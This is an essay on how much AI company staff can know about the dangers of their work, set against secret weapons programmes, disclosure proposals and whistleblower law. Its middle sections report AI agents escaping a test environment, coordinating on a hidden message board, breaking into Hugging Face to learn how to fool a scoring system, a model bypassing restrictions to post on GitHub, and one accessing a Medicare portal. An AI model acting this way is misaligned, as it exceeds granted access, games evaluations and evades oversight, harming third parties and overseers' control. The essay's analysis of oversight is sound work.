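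Classified government work is harder for a company to oversee. In April 2026, more than 600 employees of Google DeepMind and Google's cloud business wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. The Pentagon had reportedly been discussing using Google's Gemini model on classified systems. The signers were worried about lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and wrote that unless Google refused, "such uses may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that more than 18 signers were senior staff, with titles from principal to vice-president.

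This differs from Dragonfly, in which Google's managers hid a project from their own staff. DeepMind's employees had heard at a meeting in January that agreements with the military were coming, so they knew roughly what Google was planning to sell. In the case they feared, the customer would keep the secret, and Google's managers might know little more than the signers did. Even a completely open manager could then tell staff about the contract but not about its results.

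A company could try to solve this by writing limits into the contract. Anthropic tried to ban the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon cut ties with it. Senior defence officials argue that the military should be able to use commercial AI for anything legal. Even if the officials had accepted the ban, employees without clearance would have had to trust that the Pentagon was keeping to it.

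Classified work covers much more than weapons, so the letter's demand to refuse all of it is drastic. It would rule out uses that most of the signers might approve of if they could see them. The signers argued that because they couldn't see these uses, they couldn't pick out the acceptable ones. The government has its own lawyers and inspectors general to check for abuse, as a supporter of the contracts could point out. But the White House kept nearly all the relevant lawyers out of the President's Surveillance Program, and the inspectors general reported on it only years later.

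The signers also asked Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and to set up a permanent ethics board that included employees to review proposed military deals. Such a board could answer the first of the four questions, what the work is for, at least as the customer described it before signing. Board members would need security clearances to find out what the Pentagon later did with Gemini, and they could not then share what they learned with the colleagues they represented.

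## How well AI company staff can judge the danger

Many employees of frontier AI companies can at least try out the models they might worry about. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects most of these employees to lose that access when it matters most. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one by the end of the decade.

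He guessed that companies already took three to nine months, usually, to tell the public about a new capability. He expected them to tighten their security, partly by separating teams, until only a few teams, the leaders and the security staff knew what the latest systems could do. An AGI could also do much of the research itself, so the project would need fewer people than Dragonfly or Maven did. The leaders would then want to keep the secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government that might shut them down.

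Needing fewer people for a project can greatly reduce the chance that someone raises the alarm. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 95 per cent if 300 people know, but 26 per cent if 30 know.

Kokotajlo predicts that a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects company leaders to tell the President early, because a President who already knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each one might leak. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this small group believes is aligned, because a system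 with the wrong goals may try to stop people from noticing.

He used to think openness would make things worse because announcing each advance would speed up the race, and the winner might be a company that cut corners on safety or used its AGI to seize power. He now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He also came to doubt that it was enough for good people to build AGI first, since they would be tempted to abuse their power too. He would still keep the weights secret, but he wants the public to know what the systems can do and outside scientists to study them. He says he is not confident about any of this.

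The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily and the company told the public that it existed, which is nearly the opposite of what Kokotajlo feared. But only a few of OpenAI's staff used the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Neither case shows whether Kokotajlo's prediction is right, because it is about a later stage, when AI does much more of the research.

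### What employees know that outsiders don't

Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tries to estimate employees' current advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*. He thinks the private information that comes with a job at a frontier AI company would be about as useful to him as knowing now what he will otherwise learn over the next two and a half months. The median estimate from company employees he has asked was similar, though he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

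Two and a half months is not much, but Buck is an unusual outsider. He talks to company researchers all the time, hears the industry's gossip and occasionally learns what sounds like an important secret. Someone who relied on newspapers would presumably need to see much further ahead to match what insiders know. His estimate also leaves out the benefit of using the newest models for research.

In his view, employees' most important advantage is that they know how companies train models to behave safely, what goes wrong and what staff do about it. Outsiders know very little, for example, about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of misalignment and which of them are likely to make good decisions under pressure. Outsiders find this hard to judge, even though companies don't exactly keep it secret.

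Employees used to have a larger advantage over outsiders in knowing what models can do. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. Insiders also get surprised. ChatGPT's success seems to have astonished even the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most employees of American companies had expected.

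Buck considers company staff's knowledge of algorithms and model design their least important advantage over outsiders. Openly available models reveal many of these details, and most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on the rest. Exceptions include OpenAI's early work on training models to reason step by step before answering.

He estimates that having a technical job at the company closes more than half the gap between an outsider like him and its chief executive. A technical employee learns little directly about rival companies, though she may hear rumours. Some employees he knows changed their views on the danger moderately after seeing how their company trains models, while others said private information hadn't made much difference.

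Buck and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Buck thinks the employees' advantage will probably shrink for a while and then grow, perhaps by a lot, if one company uses AI to pull ahead in research and no longer needs to release its best models to compete. Gossip might then stop as well. His figure of two and a half months applies to a period when companies were still releasing most of what they built.

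### Facts that nobody has

An employee who could read every file might still not know how a model would behave. Kokotajlo himself writes that researchers cannot rigorously predict which goals a model will develop in training, and cannot measure them afterwards. On this view, the company has no answer to disclose, though more openness would let more people look for one.

Professional model testers describe similar limits. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said they now got days with a model instead of weeks. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said models had started to detect when they were being tested. A good result might then be weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

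Judging the danger can also be expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company run by Chris Canal, to build a harder cybersecurity test. Canal said that to do it responsibly, he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Testers have an interest in asking for more time and money, but OpenAI's own reports from the summer of 2026 support much of what they say.

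### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when some of its AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report includes these dates:

| Date | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission. |
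| 27 June | On-call security staff | Agents in a cybersecurity test were using the message board and moving through the network. They advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken over an internal software store. |
| 5–6 July | Leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents | They did not realize that the message board existed or that the agents' messages mattered. |
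| 16 July | Hugging Face | Somebody had broken into its systems. It told the public. |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible. |

Until early July, the knowledge was mostly scattered. Employees had seen the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders who dealt with the July takeover didn't know about the board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The break-in began the next day. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test, who may therefore have known even less.

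From then until 20 July, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that its agents were breaking into another company. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Each company had half of the explanation, and they put the halves together when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

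Ignorance doesn't excuse everything that happened. The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June and let the test continue. The report records their advice but not their reasons. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

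Senator Josh Hawley claimed that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and carried on regardless. The claim is fair for the on-call staff, but less clearly so for the company's leaders. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that an outside investigation Hawley cited did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

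Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI on that investigation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so they could fool it. Many people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

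Managers could not have told the staff this in July because nobody had worked it out yet. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later called the incident "absolutely wild" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods, which may have encouraged the behaviour. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

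### A model whose tests missed the problem

On 20 July, the day it traced the break-in to its own agents, OpenAI also described problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited group of staff had been using the model when it began to do things that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for a limited group.

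In this case, nobody knew the important fact until people used the model. An employee who had read every test result would have been too optimistic, while a colleague who had used the model for long tasks might have seen the problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, a test caught what everyday use would probably have missed. It is therefore not safe to judge a model from test results alone or from use alone.

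Some outsiders had evidence of the failure without knowing it. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on the company's internal messaging service, but the model got past its restrictions and also posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Other people working on the same problem saw the post and used its idea, presumably taking it for an ordinary contribution.

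OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The statement covered only one model under its new safeguards and may well have been true, but a colleague who read it as a general assurance about OpenAI's models would have been badly wrong.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model, which staff had asked to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the model had read patients' records.

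OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). So nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what had happened for up to 55 days, and some employees then knew for at least 29 days before the company told the agency.

During the first period, the evidence was in OpenAI's logs, but nobody had looked. A reporter asked Sam Altman, apparently before the review found the Medicare case, whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. He replied, "I mean there could be, yeah" (The Free Press Journal, *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*). That may have been all he knew, though it sounds evasive.

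Permission to read the logs would not have helped an ordinary employee much. The security team found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. By October the wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents.

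In the second period, OpenAI was withholding something it knew. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing and said the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires a planned cover-up. But Kwon agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the breach without the email.

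It isn't clear how many people at OpenAI knew about the break-in at a government agency. On 16 September the company published six reports on misbehaving models. None of them appeared to mention Medicare, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. For security reasons, OpenAI's rules set a slower reporting process for cases that affect other organizations. An engineer who relied on the six reports would have missed the break-in, which some of her colleagues had known about for a month.

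Even Altman may not have known about the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that Australia's acting prime minister met him earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned it. He may have decided not to, or his staff may not have told him about it.

Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. This is much more useful to Anthropic's staff than hearing nothing, though they still have to trust the search.

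### How much a few weeks' notice is worth

These cases allow a rough check on Buck's estimate of how much earlier AI company staff learn things than the public. An internal team saw the message board in late May, about ten weeks before OpenAI first described it publicly on 5 August. Staff recorded the Medicare case about six weeks before the Australian government announced it. His estimate therefore looks reasonable for the employees who knew, but many of their colleagues probably learned about the incidents from the news.

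But a small advantage can matter a lot if the harm happens in the meantime. Somebody who understood what the internal team saw in late May had about six weeks to stop the tests before the break-in began. Buck would have learned about the message board four weeks after it started.

This also affects how much weight to give to large numbers of worried people. More than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the speed of AI development, but a signature doesn't show what the signer had seen. If most of them had read the same reports about Hugging Face, their signatures would add little evidence of danger beyond those reports. The signers could still be right, since people can draw sensible conclusions from public facts.

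### Comparison with the weapons programmes

On most of the four questions, AI staff are much better informed than the people who worked on the secret weapons.

| Question | Oak Ridge operators | Los Alamos scientists | Biopreparat scientists | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the project for? | The war, in some way | An atomic bomb | Many believed a cover story | Powerful general-purpose models; some customers' uses are hidden |
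| What harm could it do? | Almost no idea | A good idea | They knew the diseases, but many did not know about the weapons | Published tests and their own experience; they may lack recent results and incident details |
| Does the reason for it still hold? | No way to tell | Little access to intelligence on Germany | The KGB told them that America was cheating | They can see rivals' released models but know less about the rest |
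| Who is checking it? | They saw only guards and supervisors | A few officials, and Congress barely at all | Very few people knew enough to check | Published rules and some outside reports; reasons for decisions are often missing |

AI staff know the general purpose of their work, and their employers don't need a cover story, such as a vaccine factory, to explain it. But that purpose is much less definite than a bomb's. A physicist at Los Alamos knew roughly what the Army would do with the finished weapon, if it used it at all, whereas an engineer who improves a model's reasoning may be helping a chemist, a burglar and a defence ministry, and she cannot know how much she is helping each.

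The third question also applies to employees who joined an AI company because they accepted, as Kokotajlo once did, that good people should build AGI first. Like Rotblat, they need to know how close their rivals are. They are better placed than he was, because they can use their rivals' products and have probably worked with some of the people who build them. But the unreleased models would matter most to them, and for information about those they mostly depend on rumours and on what their managers say. Managers who want to keep them at work have some reason to describe the competition as close.

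An AI company employee can also find out more about who is checking for danger than an operator at Oak Ridge could. Her company may publish its safety rules, and outsiders have investigated at least one serious incident. But the outside investigators at OpenAI concentrated on a single week in July and did not examine how the company had conducted its own investigation. An employee who read their report would learn much more about what the agents did than about why nobody stopped them.

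AI staff may be worse placed than the Los Alamos scientists to judge the harm. The physicists could predict from theory that a bomb would work and roughly what it would do, even if their colleagues in Chicago guessed its power badly. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a new model will behave over a week of unsupervised work. They have to run the model and watch it, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents did their damage while the company was running tests.

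An engineer at an AI company who doubts its claims about a model can often test them the same afternoon, though she could easily miss rare behaviour. Almost nobody in the weapons programmes had this advantage. Ken Alibek, for example, waited sixteen years for a chance to check what a KGB officer had told him about the Americans.

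## What wider knowledge costs and how insiders can be informed

People who know enough to judge a dangerous project may also know enough to help someone steal or copy it. This is a serious argument for need-to-know rules, and in one respect it is stronger for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. A government that obtained the bomb's design still had to build reactors or enrichment plants before it could make a bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. The thief may also be able to retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot get the stolen copy back.

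Training methods are in some ways harder to guard than weights, because an engineer can carry them in her head. Some test results are dangerous in themselves. Reporting that a model broke into a simulated bank does little harm, but the full record of how it did so could serve as instructions. Close access to a model can also reveal secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and design. A malicious tester or employee with access to a helpful-only version could ask it for help with a cyberattack.

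Foreign intelligence services may target senior executives as well as ordinary engineers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the board of the chipmaker Nvidia opened an investigation that month into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Need-to-know rules give little protection when the target's job requires access to almost all of a company's information.

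Sharing too much is also harder to undo than sharing too little. A company can tell its staff more later, but it cannot take back a secret that has leaked. This is a good reason for caution about sharing, though it assumes that nothing terrible happens in the meantime that a better-informed employee would have prevented.

### Klaus Fuchs

General Groves had reason to fear openness. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, began giving information to Soviet intelligence in 1941, soon after he joined British research on the bomb. In late 1943 he came to New York with the British delegation and worked on gaseous diffusion, a process used to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge. The next summer he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the core of the plutonium bomb. As a senior scientist, he could attend Oppenheimer's colloquia. In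 June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the bomb.

The Soviet Union closely copied that design for its first bomb, tested in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two, but nobody can be sure how quickly Soviet physicists would have solved the problems themselves.

The openness at Los Alamos must have helped Fuchs, but stricter compartments would not have stopped him. He worked on implosion, so he would have known about it under any workable rule. Groves had to rely on vetting to keep out spies whose work required the secrets, and the Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that Fuchs was reliable. In late 1944, security officers were accusing Joseph Rotblat based on a worthless dossier while Fuchs, who was a spy, worked in the same British delegation.

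Compartments did limit what a more junior spy could give away. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, passed on crude sketches that were far less useful than Fuchs's reports. He testified in 1951 that he had not known he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him, and that she had heard it from Julius Rosenberg, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Greenglass later admitted lying about another matter at the same trial, so his testimony is weak evidence. If this part was true, the Army had not told him the purpose of his work, and he learned it through a Soviet spy.

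Compartmentalization kept ordinary staff ignorant much more reliably than it stopped well-placed spies. By the summer of 1945, Soviet intelligence officers knew much more about the bomb than Ruth Huddleston did. Compartmentalization may still have been worthwhile, since without it spies like Greenglass could have given away more.

### The unilateralist's curse

Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, was about 19 when he began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Many years later, he said he had worried about an American monopoly on the bomb. He may have been sincere, but he made a decision for the whole world that most of his colleagues would have opposed.

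The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it will happen as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic person, who is quite likely to be mistaken.

Suppose that disclosing a project's secrets would do more harm than good, that n people know them, and that each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to disclose. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one discloses is therefore:

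1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly disclosing it, the chance of a disclosure is about 10 per cent when 10 people know and about 87 per cent when 200 do. So if a manager gives another 190 people access to get better judgement, the secret will probably leak.

But colleagues don't decide independently, because they read the same reports and eat lunch together. If the 200 people work in ten teams of 20, and each team always decides together, there are only ten independent decisions and the chance falls back to about 10 per cent. If all 200 would make the same mistake together, the chance is 1 per cent.

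People also differ in how likely they are to leak, which can make the formula too optimistic. If 199 of the 200 would never leak and the other is a spy who certainly will, the average probability is 0.5 per cent and the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of a leak, although the true chance is 100 per cent. Finding the spy would do far more good than keeping out half of the honest staff, but the Fuchs case shows how hard that can be.

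One remedy for the curse is for each person to ask why nobody else has acted. If 199 informed colleagues have kept quiet, she should wonder whether they have seen a reason she has missed. In a strictly compartmentalized project, though, she can learn little from her colleagues' silence.

The formula also applies to people who are right to raise the alarm. If each of the 200 has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing whether or not the project is dangerous, outsiders learn nothing about the danger from a disclosure. Suppose that being able to talk to somebody sensible cuts each person's chance of a wrongful disclosure to 0.2 per cent, but leaves the chance of a justified one at 1 per cent. The chance of a false alarm then falls from 87 to 33 per cent. If 5 per cent of such projects are dangerous, an outsider who hears an alarm should now think there is about a 12 per cent chance that this one is.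 These numbers are invented, but they suggest that improving the judgement of the people who know can be better than reducing how many know. The harm from a mistake also depends on what they know, since an employee who has read only a risk summary cannot leak the weights.

### Reports for staff

An insider can judge many dangers without knowing any technical secrets. Suppose a report stated that an unreleased model had taken over a simulated power grid in 12 of 20 tests, that two of the five reviewers had opposed using it inside the company, and that 400 employees were using it anyway. A reader would learn a good deal about the possible harm and about who was reviewing the model. A rival who obtained the report would learn what the model could do, which has some value, but not how to build it.

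OpenAI's staff can already request a summary of test results, though the company plans to revise the policy that gives them this right. Anthropic's staff can read its public risk reports, but it isn't clear whether they can read a fuller version.

Large developers already have to write something similar for California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict them to personnel with "a specific need to know", and the public has no right to see them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public, according to an analysis published by the Legislature.

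SB 53 does not give the company's own staff a right to read the summaries. The company could share them with little extra work or risk to its secrets, because it has already written them and left out most of the technical detail. But a company can summarize only assessments it has made, and every three months may not be often enough. The first OpenAI employees to notice its agents' message board did so in May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. With quarterly summaries, their colleagues could easily have learned of the message board only after the break-in.

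SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. On a plain reading, the ban includes statements to staff, so it would rule out many cover stories, but it would not stop managers from withholding information.

Companies could protect more sensitive results with safeguards that Charnock and colleagues suggest for outside testers, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. An employee could read a full report in a supervised room and leave without a copy. But she might remember a dangerous method, so the company would still have to remove such methods from the report, and an anxious manager could remove almost everything else too.

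### Advisers, evaluators and auditors

An employee unsure about a warning sign could ask someone outside the company who understands AI and has no stake in the project. Without naming the model or explaining how it works, she could describe the problem and ask whether staff normally use a model before testing is finished. The adviser would learn very little about the project but might help her judge whether her worry was serious. This could reduce wrongful disclosures, as the earlier example assumed.

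The arrangement fails when the answer depends on details she can't reveal. It also fails if she asks the wrong question, which is likely if a cover story has misled her about the project. A panel of advisers to whom the company had given access to those details could avoid the first problem, but it would need to be free to hear from any employee and to see documents that her manager had not chosen. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill on AI whistleblowers lists outside advisers among the people an employee can safely tell confidential facts. A lawyer is probably the safest choice, though few lawyers could judge a model's test results.

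Outside evaluators can see much more. They have often worked under tight limits, and Charnock and colleagues note that two groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper sets out three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send it questions and read its answers | Minimal information |
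| 2 | Also see some of its internal workings | Substantial information |
| 3 | See all of its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive information |

Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or exaggerate one. But more access can expose the company's secrets, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use. One is a need-to-know rule, which gives evaluators only the information their role requires but could keep an important fact from them.

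The embedded evaluators that OpenAI promised in September 2026 should have far more time. Apollo Research is due to spend four months at the company, so its main findings will probably not appear before 2027. OpenAI could let Apollo brief staff on material Apollo cannot publish, since employees have already promised to keep the company's secrets.

Such promises depend on the companies' goodwill. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

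Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed such audits in July in the FRONTIER Act. An independent organization would have to determine that a large developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents, and their own staff might learn more from these than they do now. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

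Anthropic drafted its own bill, which would place the evaluators under the Commerce Department. The AI companies might pay their salaries, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a conflict of interest. The conflict is common, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. Auditors who could lose income by failing a company have a reason to be lenient, so it would help if someone other than the company chose them.

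Even a well-paid and honest auditor could miss the danger. Staff might ignore excellent protocols. The auditor might also see only what managers chose to present, as reviewers at Google said had happened with Dragonfly. An employee who hears that the company passed its audit therefore needs to know what the auditor looked at, or she may be more reassured than she should be.

No federal law required these audits as of late 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and two weeks later Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) discussed safety rules for frontier models as a matter for the next Congress. With a Republican still in the White House, the law firm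 thought the scope and timing of any law were uncertain.

### Kokotajlo's disclosure proposals

Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to tell the public much of what they now tell only their staff. In an essay for AI Futures Project, he predicts that companies will train AGI in secret and asks chief executives to promise not to. He also suggests that once a company's models reach agreed scores on certain tests, the company should publish its internal models' best results and keep them up to date.

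At least ten thousand outside researchers would have heavily monitored access to every model the company was still using internally, but no access to the weights. The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public. Employees could criticize it on social media without asking permission.

The safety case might help insiders more than anything else on the list. Suppose it claimed that no agent had ever reached the internet without permission. An employee who had seen one do so would know that the claim was false, even if she knew nothing about the rest of the project. People in different compartments could each check the safety case against the facts they know. They could also criticize its reasoning without revealing any secrets.

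Even if each of the ten thousand researchers had only a 0.01 per cent chance of misusing a model, and they acted independently, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. Monitoring might catch that person, and even if it didn't, they would not have the model's weights. Another weakness is that a company could avoid publishing by not running the tests that trigger disclosure.

Kokotajlo concedes that less secrecy would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials are likely to exaggerate this drawback, partly because an argument that a system is safe doesn't help a rival build one. He also expects less secrecy to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to studying the models and the arguments for their safety, though that range is a guess. He is less confident in these particular policies than in his case against secrecy.

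Companies have adopted some of this voluntarily, as when Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 exists. But SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company can keep a model internal without telling the public about it, if it sends its risk summaries to the state.

### Agreements to keep quiet

In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, believing this would cost him nearly $2 million in company equity. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

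A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to reveal the company's secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it relies only on public facts. The case for secrecy supports the first but hardly the second, because criticism based on public facts reveals no secrets. Such criticism can be very useful to colleagues who are still inside and want to know why somebody left. Forbidding it can keep them from finding out, much as Rotblat's cover story about his wife did with his colleagues at Los Alamos.

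Confidentiality agreements can also restrict insiders too much. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signers were legal.

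Senator Chuck Grassley made a similar argument for his AI Whistleblower Protection Act. His office argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements AI companies allegedly use discourage people from coming forward. It is hard to establish how common such terms still are, because the agreements may be confidential.

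### What whistleblower law assumes the employee knows

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. California then included it in SB 53. The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive, from 2019, also protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal rule.

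| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and some others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they must believe | With reasonable cause, that information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | With reasonable grounds, that their information about a breach of EU law is true | Reasonably, that there is a security lapse, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
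| Whom they may tell | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Their employer or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, their superiors, or a colleague with power to act |
| State in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force, and due to apply to the AI Act since August 2026 | Not yet law at the last report, in November 2026 |

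None of these requires certainty, but each requires the employee to know something fairly definite already. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An employee who has noticed one odd thing, and reasonably puts the chance of danger at 9.5 per cent, might call that chance substantial, but she would find it much harder to say what the specific danger was.

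The OpenAI employees who saw the message board in May 2026 would probably have had the same difficulty. Agents had reached the internet without permission, which arguably counts as evading control, but few people would have predicted that this would cause a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition, so it would not help the Google DeepMind employees who worried about classified military work.

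The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people. A safety tester or security engineer probably qualifies, but a researcher who makes models more capable may not, even though she might be the first to see that something is wrong. According to the California Legislature, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill late in the process. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

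Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. They can use it with less inside knowledge because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An engineer can compare the published rules with what she sees at work, without having to show that anyone is likely to die. But she still has to see the breach, and many of the most important rules concern reviews held in meetings she doesn't attend.

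Grassley's bill protects more people and also covers dangers that are lawful. But an employee who wants to report such a danger must believe that the company has failed to respond to it properly, so she has to know about the danger and have some idea of what managers have done about it. The standard for reporting poor security is lower, since any lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology is enough. A security engineer could therefore report a lapse more easily than a colleague could report a danger posed by the technology itself.

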